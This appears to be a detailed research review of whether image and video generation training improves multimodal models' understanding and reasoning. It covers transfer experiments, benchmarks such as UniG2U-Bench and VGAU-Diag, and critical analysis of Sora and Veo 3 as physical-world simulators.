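Benchmark averages could hide the transfer of particular concepts between image generation and understanding. To look for it, Han and colleagues rendered about a million simple scenes of coloured shapes, each with captions and questions. They removed one concept, such as yellow, from either the understanding data or the generation data. For example, they could test whether a model that had drawn yellow objects, but had never answered a question about them, could name the colour.

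Learning about colours and shapes didn't transfer between understanding images and generating them. Spatial relations, size and number transferred partly from understanding to generation, so a model that had learned "front-left" from questions could sometimes draw it. Learning to generate images helped only with counting, and only slightly.

However, when the team next trained the models on data that included the missing colour or shape, models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never been trained on it. Their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher during this training. Models that had already answered questions about a colour did not learn to draw it any faster.

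Han and colleagues conclude that training on image generation builds detailed visual features that a model can't use in answers until it learns to connect them with language. They suggest this explains why other researchers see benefits in spatial and geometric tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the head-start test covered only colours and shapes, and spatial relations had shown almost no transfer from generation to understanding. The comparison models had also never seen the word "yellow" with a yellow object, so exposure to such pairs may account for part of the head start.

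### Which layers to share

Whether the skills compete depends partly on how much of the network they share. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, in which tokens exchange information, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Han and colleagues trained models on text and plain coloured backgrounds and compared them with a model trained only on text. When text and images shared every layer, text perplexity was 0.27 worse than the text-only model's. When they shared attention layers but had separate feed-forward layers, it was 0.21 better. Separating the attention layers as well reduced the gain to about 0.05.

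A plain red square contains almost nothing to learn, so the improvement can't have come from knowledge of the visible world. When the team used real photographs instead, text perplexity was 0.075 worse than with text alone, even with separate feed-forward layers. With video it was 0.052 worse, whereas Tong and colleagues had seen a slight improvement. Both video effects are close to zero, and the two teams used different video and different amounts of training, so it seems uncertain whether video helps or hurts text performance.

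In their September 2026 study of understanding-generation synergy, Wu and colleagues found that the architecture can determine whether training on both skills helps image understanding or image generation. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and gave it raw pixels instead of the output of an image encoder. When all tokens went through the same layers, adding training on generation raised the score on spatial and other vision-centred tests from 60.72 to 61.77, but the pictures were worse than those of a model trained only on generation. When all image tokens went through a new branch, the pictures improved but understanding got worse, with the score for reading text and charts falling from 66.84 to 62.11.

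A third design, which kept input images in the language branch and sent only generated images through a separate one, avoided both problems. The vision-centred score rose to 62.38, while the score for text and charts was 72.09, against 71.96 without generation. So even the best design in this experiment helped mainly with visual judgement, and only by a point or two.

Sharing layers doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a mixture-of-experts model, Tong and colleagues found that understanding and generation used nearly the same experts, with a correlation of at least 0.90 at every depth they compared. They take this as a sign that the model formed one visual representation for both tasks, consistent with the two helping each other. But in the Meta and Oxford sweeps, understanding and generation shared their feed-forward layers, and generation didn't improve understanding.

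### Facts a model can draw but not state

Even if drawing a bicycle teaches a model details that captions leave out, the model might be unable to use them in an answer. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked each result against a list of requirements. The drawings failed about 6 percent of them and the descriptions 45 percent. For example, Harry holds a sword on one Harry Potter poster, but the description gave him a wand.

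OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT-5's architecture, so the drawings may come from a partly separate model. Aerni and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, and trained only the language model inside each. After learning to draw 600 invented people from their names, the models usually drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but they did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

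In October 2026, Li, Hong and colleagues ran a broader test in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*. They invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. The training captions named the player, but only the picture showed the number. They then asked the model for the number in text, without a picture.

They also tried to connect the two skills by giving the models extra practice with half of the invented entities, then testing them on the other half. One version of this practice used ordinary text questions and answers. The other mixed text and pictures: the model drew the object, described what it had drawn and then answered. The final tests used text alone. Average accuracy was as follows:

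| Model | Draws the fact correctly | States it, no extra practice | States it, after text practice | States it, after mixed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% |

Random guessing would score about 16 percent. Li and colleagues describe the results without extra practice as direct but uneven transfer. That seems generous, because only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing on average, and mainly on a question with two possible answers. It drew 88 percent of the jersey numbers correctly but stated none of them.

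The mixed practice is better evidence that training on image generation helps. When the team kept the same examples for GLM-Omni but stopped training it on the image portions, its score fell from 26.9 percent (47 of 175 correct) to 13.7 percent (24 correct). Learning to draw therefore contributed to the improvement, at least in this model. But the gains were concentrated in a few categories, and none of the three models could state a jersey number for the remaining players. All three did better on average when they could draw a picture before answering, which the next section examines.

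### Geometry, vector graphics and 3D scenes

Training on image generation has produced clearer gains when the drawing task closely matches the skill being tested. Wu and colleagues trained a model to solve geometry problems and to draw and edit geometric diagrams. They also trained a version that described the same diagrams and edits in words, to test whether any gain came from drawing or just from more geometry data.

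| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 |
| Plus descriptions of diagrams | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 |
| Plus drawing of diagrams | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 |

Training the model to describe the diagrams raised its average score on the four tests by about 1.5 points, and training it to draw them raised the score by 3.0. So roughly half of the 3.0-point gain seems to come from the extra data and half from learning to draw. This is the best evidence in these studies that learning to generate images can improve reasoning, but all four tests involve pictures, so it doesn't show that drawing improves mathematics in text.

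The second case used vector graphics, in which code specifies the shapes in an image. Learning to draw an image from its code raised the score for writing code from an image only slightly, from 80.64 to 81.70. Learning to write the code raised the score for drawing the image much more, from 80.21 to 86.52. Understanding therefore helped generation more than the reverse, even though the two tasks are near mirror images. The jointly trained model was also better at answering questions about the image a piece of code would produce, without seeing that image.

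For 3D scenes, the drawing tasks included predicting the view after a camera movement and filling in a missing frame. Joint training improved scores on eight of nine spatial benchmarks and raised the average from 57.15 to 59.01. The experiment didn't include a version that described the same scenes in words, so extra exposure to 3D scenes may explain some of this gain.

*UnifiedVisual* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from Fudan University, compared matched and unmatched data more directly. It trained Anole, an open unified model, on the same understanding examples but varied the generation examples. Without generation examples, Anole averaged 43.7 on six tests of understanding. Adding ordinary captioned pictures lowered the average to 39.9, while adding examples that combined image generation with reasoning raised it to 46.3. But the reasoning examples also contained written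 explanations, most produced by GPT-4-class models, so the text may have helped as much as the pictures.

### Do the findings conflict?

General practice at turning captions into pictures did little for understanding in the Meta and Oxford experiments, while practice at drawing the same kind of thing that a test asks about raised scores by a few points. With the synthetic scenes, transfer failed even though the match was very close, but the model had never answered a question about the missing concept. In the geometry experiment, it was already learning to solve geometry problems, and drawing reinforced that. The most likely explanation is that generating images can strengthen a visual skill that a model is also learning in words, but rarely teaches one by itself. The head start with colours and the results of mixed practice with invented facts also fit this explanation.

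Tong and colleagues report an apparently stronger benefit. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual questions and answers, and others on 20 billion tokens of these plus 80 billion of video, captioned pictures or plain text. All the models trained on a mixture answered visual questions better than the first model. The video had no captions, so the model could learn from it only by predicting frames, which is a form of generation. But adding plain text also helped more than adding more questions, so the result is mainly evidence for training on varied data rather than more of the same. It also doesn't show whether the model had to generate the frames or could have learned as much from the same footage by joint-embedding prediction.

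The same study found a more specific use for generation in route planning, though the planning method itself relied on predicting pictures. The model received four views from a moving robot and a written movement command, and predicted the next view. It could then plan a route much as V-JEPA 2-AC plans arm movements, except that it compared predicted pictures, rather than embeddings, with the goal. Adding general video to the robot data improved planning more than adding the same amount of extra robot data did. With a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, the model performed competitively when only 1 percent of them were robot data.

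### From small models to frontier ones

The Meta and Oxford models are small and have limited capabilities. Han and colleagues acknowledge that models with more than a trillion parameters might behave differently, and suggest that such a model might use generation as an internal simulator to help with physical reasoning. No experiment described here tests that. Several of the same researchers worked on both Meta studies, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

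At larger scale, training on image generation could become more useful, but it could also require more data relative to text. Tong and colleagues estimate that, as the compute budget $C$ grows, the best amount of training data grows as $C^{0.53}$ for text and $C^{0.63}$ for images in an ordinary dense model. If that trend holds, the ratio of image data to text data needed would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at one billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model the exponents are closer, at 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. These projections extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used around $10^{21}$ operations per run, and they concern how accurately a model predicts images. Han and colleagues found that a model's images could follow prompts well with much less generation data, even though the image loss got worse.

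The main transfer tests also used still images. A model trained to predict a falling cup over many frames might learn something about motion that it couldn't learn from a photograph. Tong and colleagues did train on video, but at one frame per second, which misses most of a fall.

The choice of benchmarks may matter most for the question of general capability. The language tests cover common sense, reading and trivia, and most of the visual tests consist of short questions about a picture. None of these studies measures whether training on generation helps with long coding projects, computer use or scientific research, so they neither show nor rule out a benefit in those areas.

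## UniG2U-Bench: does drawing a picture first help a model answer?

Li and colleagues taught models invented facts, and the models answered better, on average, when they could draw the object before replying. This generate-then-answer approach resembles picturing a suitcase on its side before lifting it into a car.

But a model could also compare the suitcase's measurements in text or calculate the rotation with a few lines of code, perhaps with less compute. So drawing has to work better than these methods as well as better than a quick answer without drawing.

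### Separating the model from the drawing

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses about 3,000 questions to test when generation helps understanding. The questions cover 30 subtasks and seven kinds of reasoning: real-world applications such as route finding, geometry, physics, puzzles and games, charts, spatial relations, and perception. Wen and colleagues chose questions where they thought a drawing could help, so the benchmark should, if anything, favour drawing. They tested over 30 models and paired each unified model with the vision-language model it was based on, or the closest available match.

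This pairing gives two differences in accuracy, $A$:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=A_{\text{unified, direct}}-A_{\text{base}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{GtA}}=A_{\text{unified, drawing first}}-A_{\text{unified, direct}}$$

The first measures what changed when developers turned the base model into a unified one, and the second measures what changes when the unified model draws before it answers.

In an invented example, a base model answers 50 percent of questions correctly. The unified model built from it gets 44 percent when it answers directly and 48 percent when it draws first. Then $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is −6 points and $\Delta_{\text{GtA}}$ is +4. Drawing first helps the unified model, but the base model still scores 2 points higher, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers.

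### Drawing first usually lowers the score

Seven of the models that were retrained as a whole took the test both ways. These are their overall scores, in percent, with the differences in points:

| Unified model | Base model | Unified, direct | Unified, drawing first | $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{GtA}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.35 | 35.84 | 36.10 | +2.49 | +0.26 |
| OmniGen2 | 34.45 | 31.99 | 31.87 | −2.46 | −0.12 |
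| OneCAT-3B | 34.45 | 31.15 | 28.80 | −3.30 | −2.35 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.39 | 32.15 | 24.19 | −0.24 | −7.96 |
| MIO | 23.73 | 20.70 | 19.00 | −3.03 | −1.70 |
| Show-o2 | 33.35 | 31.59 | 26.59 | −1.76 | −5.00 |
| ILLUME+ | 33.35 | 29.54 | 27.13 | −3.81 | −2.41 |

Across the whole benchmark, 13 of the 17 unified models in the main comparison scored below their base model when they answered directly. Wen and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two training objectives. Their comparison can't establish this, because developers who add a generator usually change the training data too. In the Meta and Oxford experiments, which controlled the data, generation made little difference either way.

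Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. BAGEL's developers started from a text-only model, so Wen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-OneVision, a model it wasn't built from. OneCAT-3B, as its name suggests, is much smaller than the seven-billion-parameter model it was compared with. The paper may also contain a copying error, since JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL have identical scores in all seven categories, but another table gives different scores for TokenFlow-XL.

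Four other models each consist of a frozen base model with a generator attached, so their direct answers should match the base model's exactly. They still scored 0.5 to 1.7 points lower, which Wen and colleagues attribute to differences in software, image processing and numerical precision. A $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ of about a point is therefore too small to distinguish from noise.

The evidence on drawing is firmer because it compares each model's scores with and without drawing. Of the eleven models, counting the four frozen ones, eight did worse when they drew first, and the other three improved by at most 0.32 points. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o also fell, from 38.96 to 35.44 percent, when it used a separate image generator. Google's Gemini Pro with the Nano Banana Pro generator had the best score in the benchmark, 60.80 percent. Wen and colleagues give no score for Gemini without drawing,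 so we can't tell whether the pictures helped.

### The exceptions

Wen and colleagues report that unified models do better on spatial questions and visual illusions, and that drawing helps with problems that take several steps. The evidence is stronger for some of these exceptions than for others.

On multi-step spatial questions, six of the seven models in the table improved when they drew first. Ovis-U1 rose from 12 to 27 percent and OneCAT-3B from 32 to 39, while BAGEL fell from 26 to 25. This is the most consistent gain from drawing in the benchmark, though each score covers only about 100 questions.

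The illusion result depends heavily on one model. Uni-Video, which joins a frozen vision-language model to a video generator, recognised 50 percent of the logo shapes in illusion pictures after drawing, against 20 percent for its base model. Most of the others gained little or got worse. Wen and colleagues also highlight five illusion and spatial subtasks on which generation seems to have improved direct answers. Averaged over those five, nine of the 17 unified models beat their base model, compared with four of 17 on the whole benchmark, so the advantage is larger there but not consistent.

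The largest gains were on mazes and sliding puzzles, where the model drew the board after every move. BAGEL's score rose from 2 to 28 percent on mazes and from 1 to 19 percent on sliding puzzles. But Ovis-U1's score on sliding puzzles fell from 33 percent to below 1 percent.

*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, published in August 2026, found a flaw in the step-by-step method used by earlier evaluations, including UniG2U-Bench. With this method, some models did surprisingly well even when random noise replaced every drawing. The test asked for exactly as many moves as the shortest solution needed, which revealed how long the answer should be. When models had to estimate the remaining steps themselves, Show-o2's accuracy on easy parking puzzles fell from 56.6 percent to zero, and BAGEL's on easy box-pushing puzzles fell from 13.3 percent to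 zero. BAGEL's gain on the UniG2U-Bench mazes may therefore have little to do with its drawings.

### How a wrong picture misleads

Charts are the clearest example of how drawing first can make a model's answers worse. Ovis-U1 answered 90 percent of chart questions correctly without drawing and 32 percent after drawing. A redrawn chart can look right but have a changed label or bar height, and a model that reads its answer from that chart will get it wrong.

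Wen and colleagues found other drawings that were accurate enough but useless. For one physics question that mentioned a coin, the model drew a coin when it needed to do a calculation. Good drawings didn't guarantee better answers. GPT-4o's geometry pictures averaged 4.69 out of 5 for following the intended plan, yet its accuracy on geometry was 27 percent with or without them. GPT-4o also graded the pictures, so the score is hard to trust.

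Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, isolated the effect of the picture more carefully. They had a vision-language model write a one- or two-sentence request for a helpful image, had a generator draw it, and then had the first model answer using both the original and the new picture. They tried 13 combinations of model and generator on ten tasks. Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 results, and the average change across all 130 was a drop of 3.7 points. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the strongest of the four vision-language models on most tasks, lost the most when it used Google's Nano-Banana generator, dropping 6.9 points on average and improving on no task.

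In a further test, on finding small objects in large photographs, Yu and colleagues kept the question and the request the same and changed only what followed them. Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 60.2 percent with the request alone, 58.6 percent with a second copy of the original photograph, and 49.7 percent with the generated picture. Compared with the request alone, the generated picture corrected eight wrong answers and turned 28 correct answers wrong. The second copy lowered the score only slightly, so the drop with the generated picture came mainly from what the generator had drawn.

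A plausible but wrong picture can hurt a model's answers more than random noise does. The August 2026 study gave Qwen3.6-Plus, a stronger Alibaba model, easy mazes with different kinds of pictures. It solved 70 percent using text reasoning alone, 60 percent with random noise and only 15 percent with a picture from a different maze. With maze pictures from Nano Banana 2, a newer Google generator, it solved 83 percent, and with correct pictures made by a program it solved all of them. The model was clearly using the pictures, which is why a wrong one lowered its score so much.

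Yu and colleagues examined a small sample of wrong answers and traced 66 percent to the model's request for an image, 28 percent to the generated image and 6 percent to the final step. Often the model requested a generic enlargement that missed what the question was about, so even a perfect generator would have produced the wrong image.

### Six puzzles at three levels of difficulty

The August 2026 study avoids this problem by telling the model what to draw. Its test, VGAU-Diag, has six kinds of puzzle: walking through a maze, pushing a box onto a target (Sokoban), listing the letters along a path, clearing matching pairs of fruit (Onet), freeing a parked car, and sliding blocks (Klotski). The model first redraws the puzzle with grid lines and coordinates, then works out the moves in text. A program checks every move, and if a puzzle has a shortest possible solution length, the main score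 counts only solutions of that length. Lucky guesses therefore matter much less than in multiple-choice tests.

There are 100 puzzles of each kind, divided by the length of the solution. Easy mazes take up to 6 moves, medium ones 7 to 17 and hard ones 18 to 30. These are average accuracies over the six kinds of easy puzzle, calculated from the study's results:

| Model | Text reasoning alone | With its own grid | With a correct grid |
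|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2.5% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| LongCat-Next | 5.8% | 9.2% | 29.2% |
| Nano-Banana | 8.3% | 14.2% | 38.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.5% | 45.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.7% | not tested | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | not tested | 95.0% |

Nano Banana 2 doubled its accuracy by drawing its own grids and improved on all six kinds of puzzle. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model's own drawings can help it reason. The scores are all multiples of five points, which implies only 20 easy puzzles of each kind, but a gain on all six is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still did better with text alone than Nano Banana 2 with a correct grid.

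The study concludes that models are usually limited mainly by understanding rather than drawing, because most open unified models solved almost nothing even with a correct grid. That seems right for the weakest models, but they do so badly in every condition that we can learn little from them about what limits a better one. Replacing Nano Banana 2's own grids with correct ones added another 27.5 points, so the quality of its drawings was a serious limit too.

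The researchers also conclude that the benefit becomes unreliable as puzzles get harder. Even with correct grids, Nano Banana 2 solved 38 percent of hard mazes and no hard Sokoban, parking or Klotski puzzles. But they tested models' own drawings only on easy puzzles, so they have no direct evidence about whether drawing helps with hard ones. For stronger models, a correct grid sometimes helped most on harder puzzles. Qwen3.6-Plus went from 0 to 98 percent on hard mazes, and GPT-5.4 from 2 to 58 percent on hard Sokoban.

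### Cropping, code and views that aren't in the photograph

A program made the correct grids by overlaying lines and coordinates on the puzzle. A language model that can write code could do the same without an image generator, which might move a wall. The largest gains in the August 2026 study are therefore better evidence for giving models drawing tools than for training them to generate pictures.

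Cropping has the same advantage. When Qwen3-VL asked to enlarge part of a photograph, Yu and colleagues tried both cropping the original pixels and having a generator produce the enlarged view. On the same 43 questions, 72.1 percent of answers were correct with cropping and 51.2 percent with generation. The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 37 points, but the direction makes sense because a crop can't introduce an object that wasn't in the photograph, though it can miss the right area.

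Another alternative is longer reasoning in text, which raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 15.8 points on one set of chart questions. Adding a generated picture lowered it by 2.1 points. But on ERQA, a test of reasoning about robots and their surroundings, longer text reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 7.6 points. In a separate run on ERQA, ten successive image edits raised accuracy from 42.5 to 45.5 percent.

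Generating a picture should help more when the picture needed shows something that isn't in the original. Yu and colleagues saw a consistent gain on only one task, which was judging whether an object would fit in a particular place. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 combinations, by as much as 23.8 points. They suggest that drawing the object in place helps because it shows exactly the scene the question is about. However, when they held the written request fixed for one combination, the picture added only 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −5.7 to 8.6. Much of the gain may have come from writing down what to look for.

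Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026), in *How and What to Imagine?*, studied a task that is harder to solve by cropping. The model sees two partly overlapping photographs of a room and has to answer questions such as which side of the sofa the lamp is on. They trained BAGEL to draw a panorama joining the two views before it answered. After ordinary training, removing the panorama barely changed its accuracy, so the model had learned to draw the panorama but not to use it.

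To fix this, they hid half of one photograph from the part of the process that answers, but not from the part that draws. The model then had to get the missing information from its own panorama. Trained on about 8,000 computer-generated examples, this version scored 6.7 points higher than the original BAGEL on photographs of real scenes, though some of that gain may come from the extra training on spatial questions. Views from above contained useful information too, but the model couldn't learn to draw them reliably.

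Even then, the model may not need to produce a full picture. *Oddin* (2026) replaces intermediate images with compact internal tokens and generates an image only when the user wants one as the final output. The paper found that these tokens attended to the regions of the input that the intermediate picture was supposed to show. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) keeps the pictures but estimates early on whether each one will be useful, so that the model can avoid finishing a bad one.

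### The idea or the models?

The failures come largely from the limits of today's models. Correct pictures help strong models a great deal on some puzzles, and Nano Banana 2 gained from its own pictures when the researchers told it what to draw. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had to decide for itself what pictures to ask for, lost accuracy. Training could improve a model's ability to choose a useful picture, draw it accurately and rely on it only when it is right.

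But better drawing wouldn't settle the argument in favour of image generators, because tools will improve as well. A fair test would give the same frontier model the same questions and the same total compute in three conditions. It would only reason in text in the first, could crop, measure and write drawing code in the second, and could use its own image generator in the third. A fourth run, with correct pictures supplied, would show how much the model could gain from perfect drawings.

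The model should also be free not to draw, because a test that requires a drawing for every question penalises generation for pictures a sensible user would not request. When Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL that choice, it used the generator on only 2 to 12 percent of questions, and its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of its accuracy with text alone.

The choice of questions matters just as much. GPT-5.4 already solves most of the easy puzzles in text, and a program can draw a grid over any of the others. A harder test would include questions such as how a crumpled shirt would look laid flat, or whether a sofa seen in two photographs could turn the corner of a staircase. It would also need longer tasks in which a spatial judgement is only one step, such as planning a robot's work in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the image generator beat code and cropping on such a test at equal cost, it would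 add something to general capability that those tools could not easily replace.

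## Sora and Veo 3 as models of the physical world

Unlike a single picture of a sofa at the top of a staircase, a video of the move has to show how the sofa got there. A generator that has learned how sofas, walls and gravity behave will show where the sofa gets stuck. Several researchers and AI companies have argued that training on video teaches a model this kind of physical knowledge. Meta's transfer experiments used mostly still images, so they provide little evidence for or against this claim.

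### OpenAI's claim that video generators become simulators

OpenAI made the boldest version of this argument in February 2024, when it introduced Sora, a video generator it has since shut down. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) calls scaling such models further a promising path to capable simulators of the physical and digital world. On Sora's launch page, OpenAI (2024) called the ability to understand and simulate the real world an important milestone for achieving AGI.

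Sora is a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the video, divided into small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. This design has no built-in rule that space has three dimensions or that objects continue to exist when out of view.

OpenAI therefore thought it significant that Sora's videos were often consistent with these facts. As the camera moved, people and objects kept consistent positions in space, which OpenAI called 3D consistency. They also often reappeared unchanged after leaving the frame or passing behind something, which psychologists call object permanence. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks in it. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated footage of the game, including the player's moves.

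OpenAI also listed failures in Sora's videos. Glass didn't shatter correctly, food didn't always change when someone ate it, objects appeared from nowhere, and long videos became incoherent. The report showed example videos but gave no success rates, so readers couldn't tell how often Sora got such things right.

A reader also couldn't tell why the model got them right. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple that may fall because the model has learned something about gravity, or only because the prompt asked for a falling apple.

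OpenAI addressed a version of this problem when it released Sora 2 in September 2025. It said that earlier generators distorted reality to satisfy the prompt, so a basketball might jump into the hoop after a player missed, whereas in Sora 2 the ball would rebound off the backboard. OpenAI argued that a useful simulator has to be able to show failure as well as success. It also showed gymnastics routines and backflips on a paddleboard, but acknowledged that the model still made many mistakes. The basketball example is a better test than the burger because the video has to depart from what the player was trying to do, though it is still an example that OpenAI chose.

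### Can a model learn a law of motion from video?

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, removed the prompt altogether. They trained video generators on simulated scenes and gave them only the opening frames, from which the laws of motion determine everything that follows. They describe such a scene as

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\delta F(z_t),\qquad I_t=R(z_t)$$

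Here $z_t$ is the true state of the scene at frame $t$, such as the position and speed of a ball. $F$ is the physical law that gives the state's rate of change, $\delta$ is the time between frames, and $R$ draws the state as a picture, $I_t$. The generator receives only the pictures. To predict correctly under all conditions, it would have to learn something equivalent to $F$.

The scenes were very simple: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling in a curve. Kang and colleagues trained models of 22.5 million to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each scene. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program measured the ball's speed in every generated frame and compared it with the speed in the simulator.

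The models were almost perfect when conditions were within the range of their training videos. For the ball at constant speed, the largest model trained on the most data had an average speed error of 0.012. The measuring program had an error of 0.010 when Kang and colleagues ran it on the simulator's own videos, so the model had almost no room to improve. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

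Training on more videos didn't fix this. A medium-sized model's error in unfamiliar conditions was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000, and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

Further experiments suggest that the models had learned to imitate similar training videos instead of learning the law. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on slow and fast balls. When the opening frames showed a ball at medium speed, the generated ball sped up or slowed down towards a speed from the training videos, although nothing had pushed it. They trained another model on fast balls that moved in both directions. When the opening frames showed a slow ball moving right, the generated ball sometimes turned round and moved left, apparently because a mirrored training video was the closest match.

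Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, because the model imitates the most similar example it has seen rather than applying a rule. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square, and did the equivalent in all 1,400 test cases. It matched examples by colour and changed the shape to fit. Colour also took priority over size and speed. This preference for colour may help explain why objects in generated videos change shape.

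The models did much better at combining familiar things in new ways. Kang and colleagues tested this with a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Choosing four of eight kinds of object gives 70 combinations, and they kept 10 of these for testing. Human judges found 67 percent of the largest model's videos of the new combinations physically implausible when it had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10 percent when it had trained on 60. The total amount of video also rose tenfold, so this comparison alone can't show that variety mattered more than quantity. But in the experiments with missing speeds, adding some medium-speed balls improved predictions even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

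Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone isn't enough for a video generator to discover physical laws. Their experiments support this for small models trained on only a few kinds of moving shape. Even these models predicted well when a scene fell between their training examples. Sora and its successors trained on far more varied video, so many everyday scenes probably fall between theirs. A person who correctly predicts the motion of an unusually fast ball also draws on a lifetime of watching other objects move. The results are more worrying for uses that depend on rare events, such as predicting how a robot will fail, because the closest training video may show a success.

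Physics-IQ, a test that Motamed, Culp and colleagues published in January 2025, used filmed experiments instead of simulations. The researchers filmed each scene, such as a row of falling dominoes, twice and compared the models' continuations of the opening with the real footage. Even two real takes differ slightly, so a score of 100 percent meant that a model's videos were as close to the real footage as a second take was. The best model scored 29.5 percent and Sora about 10, although Sora's videos were the hardest for another AI model to tell from real ones. Those generators are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the results still show that people can't judge a generator's physics by how realistic its videos look.

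### Veo 3 and tasks it wasn't trained for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked whether one video generator could replace many specialised programs, as language models trained to predict text had replaced separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions. "Zero-shot" means the model received an instruction but no training for the task.

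The team gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a starting picture and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video. To have it find the edges of objects, for example, the team asked for black outlines to appear while the objects faded away. The team analysed 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks it judged by eye and seven it measured more systematically.

Veo 3 attempted each of the 62 tasks 12 times. The tasks ranged from sharpening a blurred photograph to rolling a burrito, and some involved physical effects such as buoyancy and air resistance. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. This standard is generous, especially for physics, where a model that produces varied videos will sometimes be right by accident. The researchers left physics out of the seven measured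 tasks because other benchmarks already covered it.

On those seven tasks, Veo 3 was usually much better than Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 got the number right about as often as chance, while Veo 3 did so up to 93 percent of the time. On mazes of 5 by 5 squares, Veo 2 solved 14 percent and Veo 3 solved 78 percent. Both models were worse than chance at completing visual analogies that involved rotation or reflection.

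The comparison with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, was closer. At colouring in each separate object, Veo 3 scored 0.74 and Nano Banana 0.73, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outlines. Nano Banana equalled or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved no irregular ones, and Veo 3 was far ahead at completing symmetrical patterns. Specialised programs still did better at perception. One program for finding edges scored 0.90, against 0.77 for Veo 3.

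Most of these figures for Veo count the best of ten attempts, which makes a large difference. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$P_{10}=1-(1-p)^{10}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. A $P_{10}$ of 78 percent requires a $p$ of only about 14 percent. Since some mazes are harder than others, Veo 3's average rate per attempt must have been somewhat higher than that, but it could have been far below 78 percent.

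Best-of-ten scores are reasonable for mazes because a program can check each path and discard those that cross a wall. They would mean much less for predicting the physical world. Someone who generates ten videos of a sofa on a staircase, and sees it get through in three, still doesn't know whether the real sofa will fit. Wiedemer and colleagues list moving a sofa through a small door and showing how to fold laundry among Veo 3's failures.

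It is also uncertain how much of the reasoning happened in the video model. Google's system uses a language model to rewrite the instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot navigation task from the picture. But when Gemini received the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on the smaller ones and fell behind only at 9 by 9 squares.

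Wiedemer and colleagues see video frames as a counterpart to a language model's written reasoning steps, and call this "chain-of-frames". Their results support the idea for some visual puzzles. But the score on the symmetry task varied by as much as 64 percentage points with the wording of the instruction. The team reasonably concludes from this that its results understate what Veo 3 can do. The variation also means that users can't rely on the model without first finding the right wording.

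### MMGR: good at sport, bad at Sudoku

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MMGR*, gave image and video generators 1,853 problems in three areas: abstract reasoning, finding a way through real buildings, and everyday physics. The video generators were Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba. The image generators included Nano Banana and its successor, Nano Banana Pro. These are the best scores the paper reports for each kind of generator on seven of the tasks:

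| Task | Image generators | Video generators |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 9.17% | 3.67% |
| Sudoku | 8.60% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 28.07% | 11.67% |
| Mathematics | 72.69% | 10.61% |
| Short walk to a visible target | 75.83% | 60.00% |
| Route seen from above | 33.05% | 19.49% |
| Movement matched to a map | 37.29% | 11.02% |

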